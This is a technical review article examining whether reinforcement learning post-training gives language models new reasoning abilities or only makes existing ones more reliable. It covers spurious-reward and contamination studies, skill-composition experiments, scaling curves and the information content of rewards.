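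After another 2,000 steps of training, however, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues found features that the model needed for arithmetic, but strengthening them in the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from RL. They conclude that short RL mainly brings out existing abilities and that sustained RL can also modestly improve reasoning.

### Rewards that carry no information

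In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly useless rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

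A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to produce the better answers. But the result did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models, which mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward was unrelated to correctness.

A random reward can still change a model because of clipping, the GRPO rule that limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. Within the limits, random pushes up and down cancel out on average. Clipping blocks further upward pushes once the probability has risen by 20%, and further downward pushes once it has fallen by 20%. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore only block downward pushes on it, so tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

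Shao and colleagues found that this training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more likely to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 61% of the time, and answers without it 28%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest another explanation, that the Qwen model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, its rate was zero. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also describes the training as activating memorised answers, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination.

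For a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Training with random rewards brought no reliable improvement. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the base model. Sixteen attempts is too few to prove that the model gained a new ability, but the result does show that correct rewards had an effect that random rewards did not.

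*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause unresolved, partly because some gains from random rewards also appear in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when models were trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

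The starting score may be misleading too. Wu and colleagues found that the chat format used in these tests considerably lowers the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only restores the score the model gets without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures to expose such discrepancies. Shao and colleagues now say in a revised abstract that random rewards can produce large gains without improving capability.

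The random-reward result therefore suggests that a 20-point gain on MATH-500 is not enough to show that RL taught a Qwen2.5 model anything. It does not show that correct rewards only elicit what a model can already do, since they clearly did better than random ones on AIME 2025 and on the arithmetic problems.

Contamination also affects the crossing curves, because a base model that has memorised a solution may reproduce it within a few hundred attempts. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B could complete the text of 21% of problems in MATH-500 and 13% in AIME 2024, but fewer than 1% in Minerva. Memorised questions therefore probably don't explain the larger Qwen model's nine-point lead on Minerva.

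### Small models, short runs and rare successes

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a few hundred steps of training. In a NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same outcome in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a stronger reasoning model from the French company Mistral. They nevertheless restrict their conclusion to current methods, and leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond its base model's abilities. An experiment that stops after 450 steps cannot rule this out, particularly when a rare success has to occur by chance before RL can reinforce it.

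It is also debatable whether a model has an ability if it produces the right answer only once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing random tokens would eventually write any proof, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This is reasonable for programming or formal proofs, where a machine can check 1,000 attempts overnight. It is much less reasonable for a doctor who asks about a drug interaction and gets one correct answer among 999 wrong ones. A model that is right nine times out of ten can do something for that doctor that its base model could not.

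Reliability also affects which problems a model can solve next, because gains on the separate steps of a long solution multiply. The base model may already be able to produce every step, in which case RL has, by the strictest definition, only made existing answers more likely. Even so, no practical amount of sampling from the base model might have found the whole solution.

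## Evidence that reinforcement learning produces new skills

Suppose a task has five steps, and a language model gets each of them right 20% of the time. If errors are independent, the model completes the whole task in 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.03%, of its attempts. If RL on easier tasks then raises its success rate on each step to 80%, it completes the whole task in 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, of attempts. The model now often solves a task that it almost always failed before, even though RL added no step that it couldn't already do.

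This example supports both sides of the debate. With five steps, sampling the base model 1,024 times gives a 28% chance of at least one success, so it is fair to say that RL made an existing solution more likely. But with ten steps, the same practice raises the success rate from about one in ten million to 11%. No practical number of attempts from the base model would reliably have found the longer solution, so RL has created an ability by Li and Liu's finite-budget test.

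The easier tasks are essential because only about one in every 390 groups of eight attempts at the five-step task would contain a success for RL to learn from.

### Practice on single steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests this explanation on four invented algebraic systems, which no model could have memorised. In one of them, each element is a row of three letters, and combining two elements adds the letters in each position, counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on, and returning to A after Z. Combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations for 100 steps of GRPO, then tested them on 800 chains of two to five operations.

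Before training, the models failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. A model's success on the whole chain correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

A model that fails 128 times in a row may still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, so the models might have solved many of these chains before training if given a few thousand attempts. The increase is still large. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

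Multiplying the success rates of individual steps assumes that the model will carry each result into the next step. The notation probably made that easy here, since any model trained on arithmetic has been trained on long sums. In a less familiar task, a model can perform every step correctly on its own and still fail to connect them.

### Learning to combine functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function had a meaningless name and changed a string of letters. For example, `func_16` removes a letter that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab", and `func_15` puts a pair of marks around each letter. The researchers first showed the model each function's code and collected the model's correct solutions. They then trained it to reproduce those solutions without seeing the code, so that it had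 to remember what each function did.

The researchers then trained the model with RL, rewarding it for the correct final string, and tested it on functions left out of this stage. One version practised only single functions and reached about 90% accuracy on them. It scored below 25% on two nested functions and close to zero on three, whereas it should have scored about 81% and 73% if combining functions only required getting each one right.

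Another version practised nested pairs of functions, such as `func_15(func_16("aab"))`. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although it never practised with more than two. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, sort the mistakes on three nested functions. The version that practised single functions mostly ignored the nesting or misread it. The version that practised pairs never ignored it, and its most common mistake was misapplying one function.

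The pass@k results help explain why Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up with RL-trained ones. With one or two functions, more attempts narrowed the gap between the trained model and its starting point. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies used problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, so there was little need for new skills to develop during RL. Correct answers are also less likely to be lucky guesses here than on AIME, because a string of letters is much harder to guess.

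Imitating correct answers to the same pairs worked much less well. The researchers repeatedly sampled answers, kept the correct ones and trained the model to reproduce them, a method called rejection fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions, while the model trained with RL scored 64% and 27%.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a similar difference and looked for its cause. They pretrained a network on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. Suppose one rule replaces AB with C and another replaces CD with E. A model that has learned both can turn ABD into CD and then E, but it could also learn to turn ABD directly into E. RL first made the single replacements more reliable, then began to produce and reuse valid shortcuts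 like this. Rejection fine-tuning improved quickly at first but levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. This may be because rejection fine-tuning trains only on successful attempts, some of which contain bad steps, while RL also makes the steps in failed attempts less likely.

Abdulsalam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false values with operations such as AND and OR. After training, the model could find compressed solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It also used these shortcuts with new variables and in one kind of problem that had never required them during training.

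### Combining skills in other tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested whether practice with nested string functions helps in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. It solved about 20% after RL on single string functions, and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. Neither kind of RL included Countdown problems. Skill at combining functions thus carried over to Countdown, but only when the model already knew the basics of the game. A model that practised pairs without first learning them failed completely.

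Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The expression (2 + 3) × (5 − 4) is balanced, because it joins two calculations of equal size. The expression 5 × (4 − (3 − 2)) leans to the right, because each smaller calculation is on the right-hand side of the one that contains it. The trained models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised and used tree shapes that were absent from training, so they were reusing parts of solutions. They learned shallow balanced trees before deep unbalanced ones and remained unreliable on trees that lean to the right. These trees may be harder because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the first number, such as the 5 in the example, before it has written the rest.

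Similar training helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After training that included such pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These scores are averages over single attempts, so they do not show whether the base models could have solved the chains with more attempts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not teach a model to combine them.

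### When models fail to combine what they know

RL does not always teach a model to combine skills, even when the training problems require it. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of elements. RL on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but no improvement when it had included no chains, even though the model could do every part.

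The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One difference is that Yuan and colleagues started RL on two-part problems, while this experiment started on three-part problems. A model that has never carried a result from one part to the next probably fails almost every three-part problem, so RL has almost no successes to reinforce. If so, a few two-part examples matter because they produce the first successes.

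*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a stronger negative result. Models had to write programs by combining 119 basic operations, a task at which the base model always failed. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to combine operations, and RL maintained this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. The result held for Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and for Llama-3.1-8B.

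The fine-tuning examples worked only if they had no shortcuts. For instance, an example that makes two quarter turns of a picture teaches little about combining operations if the operations also include a half turn, which gives the same result in one step. Ma and Anand found that a handful of examples without shortcuts was enough, while ten times as much data with shortcuts had no effect.

Their task is also harder, which may explain the conflict with the string experiments. The expression `func_15(func_16("aab"))` gives the functions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out. A model that writes a program has to choose the operations. With 119 of them, there are about 14,000 possible sequences of two and 1.7 million of three, although many make no sense because one operation's output can't serve as the next one's input. Each extra step therefore makes a first success by chance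 much rarer.

### From no successes to full success

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way to train a model on problems that it never solved. Their collection of programming problems, DELTA, includes puzzles modelled on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the strips of coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in any model's training data.

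In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL gave a reward only when a program passed all its tests, so every attempt scored zero and the model learned nothing.

The researchers then gave partial credit. A program that sorted six robots out of ten correctly now scored higher than one that sorted five, so the model could improve before it had solved anything. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 passing every test. But the model made 768 attempts per training step, so even a rate near one in 10,000 would produce a full success about once every 13 steps.

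At that point the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole family. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for a network's sudden improvement after a long period of little visible progress.

This is some of the strongest evidence that RL can create an ability. With 100 test puzzles and 128 attempts at each, the base model failed about 12,800 times, which puts its average success rate below roughly one in 4,000 at the 95% confidence level. The training supplied only test results, so neither memorised solutions nor imitation of a stronger model can explain the gain. The tests gave more information than a pass or fail, however, and the model needed it to get started.

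Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were similar enough to the original family. After some basic puzzles, one version of the model practised recognising patterns of colours and then mastered the original family. Another version practised puzzles of about the same difficulty that treat the colours as digits of a number, and it then made little progress on the original family. In a harder family, the model never wrote a complete solution, even with partial credit.

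### Strategies that the training did not reward

Finding a new approach to a problem may be harder than combining familiar steps. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 mathematics problems, each requiring a particular method. They then tested it on harder versions of those problems, on problems that combined skills it had practised separately, and on problems that needed a different method.

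RL often helped with harder versions of tasks the model had practised. On a type of logic puzzle where the model started at about 30% accuracy, its accuracy rose by 53 points on puzzles harder than those it had practised. But when the model practised finding greatest common divisors at the first four levels of difficulty, its accuracy at the fifth stayed at 3%.

RL improved accuracy much less on combinations of skills than on the separate skills. It raised accuracy on problems about rotating polygons from 13% by nearly 70 points, but problems that combined two practised skills mostly improved little or not at all. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one. Yuan and colleagues offer the likely explanation that this training never rewarded the model for combining skills. Their own model also failed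 to combine functions when it had practised only single ones.

The results were worst when the familiar method stopped working. In one example, the training problem asks how many five-letter words someone can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts. A solver can go through the cases by the number of Cs. The test problem asks for the number of words of length $n$ when there are $n-1$ copies of each of three letters. Listing cases is now hopeless, but the only impossible words are those that repeat one letter throughout, so the answer is

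$$3^n-3$$

After RL, accuracy on problems that required this kind of change was often 0%. Accuracy rose ten points on one group of problems, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on the simplest ones. On matrix problems, RL raised accuracy by 56 points on the practised type but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the unfamiliar type. The training had probably strengthened a habit that did not suit the new problems.

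*DELTA* gave a similar result with programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems with one complication each, such as gravity or a moving container. The trained model then solved 60–70% of problems in several combinations of these complications, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues think combining skills worked better here than in *OMEGA* because merging two pieces of simulation code doesn't require a new strategy.

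The model's score stayed near zero on starting positions that make the ball repeat its path perfectly. Sun and colleagues say this is because these cases need a qualitatively new solution. I find this test harder to interpret than the mathematical ones, because an accurate general simulator should reproduce these repeating paths too. Small numerical errors may account for some of the failures.

All these tests measured whether practising an old strategy also produces a new one, and it mostly did not. This shows a limit on how far training generalises, but not what happens when the reward requires the new strategy. In the coloured-tape puzzles, the reward did require an unfamiliar method, and the model learned it once partial credit had made success achievable.

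### Three weeks of training

Most of these experiments lasted a few hundred steps. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for longer, using about 16,000 GPU hours, or about three weeks on 32 chips. The model had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The RL used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions.

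Long runs tend to stall because the model's answers become too similar. The team kept the answers varied by sampling at a high temperature, raising the upper clipping limit and adding a small penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model. When progress stopped, they replaced the frozen copy with the current model, so the penalty no longer counted the changes made so far. In the idealized formula for RL with this penalty, each reset lets training multiply the odds of a correct answer by another factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight.

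Accuracy with one attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 25.1 in science. The average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, but part of that gain came from formatting answers correctly. The starting model often put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags, and so failed even easy arithmetic. On harder types of puzzle, the trained model often made little progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

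*Scaling Up RL* does not compare the trained model with the starting model when each gets many attempts at a problem, so its results could reflect either new abilities or greater reliability. The group's earlier paper, *ProRL* (2025), addressed that question more directly. According to Sun and colleagues, it found that long training let a model solve more of certain two-dimensional letter puzzles that the starting model did poorly on. *Scaling Up RL* does show that a small model can keep improving for far longer than the short experiments ran, which weakens any conclusion based on where those experiments stopped.

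### Problems just beyond the model's reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to reconcile the conflicting results by controlling all of their models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that needed two to ten operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

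On new problems of the same length, RL raised the success rate for single attempts but never raised pass@128, just as studies of existing models had found. When the researchers instead trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve in 128 attempts, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where it had been close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence" and suggest retesting the model as it improves, because problems that used to be out of reach will move into this range.

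They also varied what the models knew about a setting. Pretraining included long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. RL then used problems of all lengths from both. If the second setting made up 1% of the pretraining data (100 million of 10 billion tokens), the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems in it. With 0.1% or none, the models failed.

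Training the models further on predicting text before RL made the RL more effective. The researchers spent part of a fixed computing budget on next-token training with 11- to 14-operation problems, a stage they call mid-training, and the rest on RL. This combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mid-training with a little RL worked best on problems of the length the models had practised, while more RL helped on longer problems.

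These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning produces new skills only under fairly specific conditions. The model must already have the component skills, the training problems must reward combining them, and there must be room to improve on what the base model would achieve with many attempts. Some attempts must also succeed during training, or partial credit must lead the model to its first success. Even these conditions may not be enough, as the harder factory puzzles and the results of Ma and Anand show.

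When all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, a stronger model can help by supplying hints. In their June 2026 curriculum study, which used such hints, Cai and colleagues reported an average gain of 9.8 points in pass@256. The gain shows that RL combined with teaching can widen the range of problems a model solves, but it doesn't show how much the reward contributed. The most capable model in the world has no stronger teacher, so on an unsolved problem it would need partial credit, related easier problems or a lucky first success.

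## What more training compute buys

Leading developers run RL on far larger models, and for far longer, than most of the experiments on new skills did, but they publish much less about their methods. DeepSeek gave the first detailed public account of a large run in January 2025, when it released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length from rewards alone.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the researchers suspected human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer. Training rewarded the model for correct answers, which a program checked against a known result or a set of tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags.

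Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers, far above the average human competitor. (An earlier version of the paper gave 71.0% for single attempts, a figure that still appears in commentary such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).)

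The model's answers grew much longer during training, although DeepSeek didn't reward length. At one point the model suddenly began writing "wait" more often as it went back over earlier steps. After 8,200 steps DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but when DeepSeek tested an extra reward for keeping to one language, accuracy fell slightly.

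R1-Zero shows that a large model can learn long, self-correcting reasoning without demonstrations of it. It is weaker evidence that RL creates new ability, because the base model already got about one AIME attempt in six right. On training problems of that difficulty, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both a success and a failure, so RL would usually have correct attempts to reinforce.

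The base model's pretraining text might also have included reasoning that other AI models wrote. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a run that makes this explanation less likely. Microsoft pretrained a trillion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, tried to remove anything AI had generated, and used no outputs from other companies' models. The model had seen no reasoning traces when RL began, and it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 after training. It had still learned from a great deal of human mathematics, which Microsoft emphasised in a further stage of text prediction before RL.

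### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict what a longer run would achieve from its early results. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

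Here $R_0$ is the success rate before RL, and $R_C$ is the rate after training with compute $C$. The ceiling $A$ is the rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 4,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 2. It reaches 36% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 45% after 4,000, 54% after 8,000, about 58% after 16,000 and 59.5% after 32,000. The first two doublings each add nine points, and the last adds just over one.

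Some training choices raised the ceiling. The software that wrote the attempts and the software that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which distorted the update because it divides one by the other. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing the clipping rule in *DAPO* with one that caps a token's weight but lets it keep contributing also helped. Larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling too, but they slowed progress at first, so a short experiment would have favoured smaller batches and shorter answers.

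Other choices, such as how to rescale the rewards, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. But choices don't divide cleanly into those that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, and when they reversed one choice at a time, the ceiling barely moved, even for numerical precision. The ceiling therefore depends on the particular combination of model, problems and software. A plateau in a small experiment may come from details such as rounding errors, so it is poor evidence of a limit on RL in general.

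In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. This helps in planning training runs, but such predictions are fairly easy once a curve has begun to flatten. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Based on three repeated runs, the uncertainty in the performance ceiling is about two percentage points. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth as much RL compute, so some of what looks like a limit of RL is a limit of the starting model.

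The curves plot the average success rate of single attempts at new problems from the same collection as the training problems. They do not show how well the skill transfers to other subjects, or whether the trained model solves any problem its base model could not solve in 1,000 attempts.

### What the larger runs of 2026 found

Developers' reports from 2026 describe steady gains without a visible ceiling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, including on tasks outside the training set. Microsoft AI reports the same pattern over thousands of steps. These results could also fit an S-shaped curve, because its middle section is almost straight when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of training steps (the nine-point gains in the example above would lie on a line). If a run ends on that section,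 its results don't show where the ceiling is.

Meta also reports that pass@16 rose along with pass@1 on the training problems, and concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning. Sixteen attempts are too few to confirm this, since base models in the study by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the RL-trained models.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on about 1.6 million attempts each, then made the comparison at 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, the most common result was the familiar rise in pass@1 and fall in pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a task that the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, adding 5,000 coding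 problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in coverage.

The researchers also classified the strategies in 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, every base model solution compared all pairs of matches directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 solutions used a faster search. The base model may still have been capable of these strategies, since one that it used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

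Cheng and colleagues found that fitted curves predicted later training more reliably for some subjects and training sets than for others. The curves of Khatri and colleagues come mostly from mathematics, so it is risky to apply them to RL as a whole.

More pretraining also helps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models on human games and then with RL, and found that longer pretraining kept improving pass@k at large $k$. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, which describes a model from the coding-software company Cursor, Rush likewise reports that better text prediction before RL led to better results after it. Larger budgets thus seem to expand what a model can solve partly by improving the base model. RL then lets the model solve more of those problems reliably, and sometimes adds new ones where the base model was weak.

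### How much a score can teach

RL needs so much computing partly because a score contains very little information. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss, and less when the result is easy to predict. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
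| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |

If a model succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts, each success provides about ten bits of information because it is so unlikely, while each failure provides almost none. A thousand attempts provide about 11 bits in total. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model has to write ten million tokens to get those 11 bits.

In pretraining, a model is corrected on every token. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much more information this provides than RL. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of that, which leaves about 3 bits to learn per token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for long mathematical reasoning, and less than one bit per million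 tokens for software tasks that take a person more than an hour. Overall, he concludes that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computing.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, supports the idea that RL gives a model little information to store. It tests a method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest add-on has 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the model's total. In RL on mathematics problems, training this add-on worked as well as training the whole network. One of these runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its scores contained at most 320,000 bits. When trained to imitate large sets of examples, small add-ons ran out of capacity and learned less well than the whole network.

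By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At 3 bits each, those tokens would contain about eight million times as much information.

### Why a few bits can be enough

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord points out, and some bits are more valuable than others. Most of the information in a hasty website comment concerns its exact wording, which doesn't help solve problems, whereas knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task.

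A score also need not contain the solution, because the model has already written it. Identifying one successful attempt among 1,000 takes about ten bits, but that attempt may be 10,000 tokens long and contain a complete method. The training update makes all of it more likely. This probably explains how 660 kilobytes of scores could raise an AIME result from 15.6% to 77.9%. It is also consistent with the view that RL mostly selects from what a model can already write.

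A system can surpass human level even when the results it learns from contain few bits of information. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games contained at most about 29 million bits, but the program became far stronger than human players because its search used the rules of Go to work out a detailed training target for every move.

Developers can also give richer feedback. If a program is scored by how many of ten tests it passes, there are 11 possible scores, so each score can carry up to 3.5 bits. Partial credit like this led the model in the coloured-tape puzzles to its first complete solutions. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits per score, however finely graded. Judging each step of an attempt provides more information, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that the judging models also use computing power.

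Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct a single step in an attempt that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The model might try to use a tool that doesn't exist, get an error message and carry on. Because this mistake hardly affects the final score, Cursor inserts a hint just before it, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities when the hint is absent. Every token at that point provides a training signal, as in pretraining, but a person or an automated system has to notice the mistake and write the hint.

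Ord suggests that, because of the shortage of information, RL will make models much better at the tasks developers choose but produce few of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining. The evidence so far is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

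### The price of further gains

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares their slopes. A hundred times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundred times more test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, matching the gain from test-time compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000 times, which fits the estimate.

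Ord argues that such increases were affordable only because RL started from almost nothing. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times more of it adds about 9% to the total training cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before further increases in RL became too expensive.

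Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points read off charts, and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis. Better methods also change how steeply accuracy rises with compute. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, it rose more than twice as steeply under ScaleRL as under GRPO, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. Epoch AI adds that companies had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs.

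Ord's exchange rate applies to tasks that a model can already solve by thinking for longer. According to Epoch AI, more RL has also let models do tasks, including long software tasks, that they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute. These tasks usually still require long outputs, so RL and test-time compute are complements more than substitutes.

### How much computing goes into RL

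R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. This figure may overstate how much calculation RL involved, because much of the time in RL goes to generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15–35%. At the midpoints of these ranges, RL would use about 2% as many calculations as pretraining.

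The share has since grown much larger, at least at some companies. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart, which Ord reproduces, suggesting that its Grok 4 model used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the model had 20 times more RL than the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining itself. Cursor gives no absolute figures, and its share may not be typical, because coding is a narrower aim than a general chatbot's.

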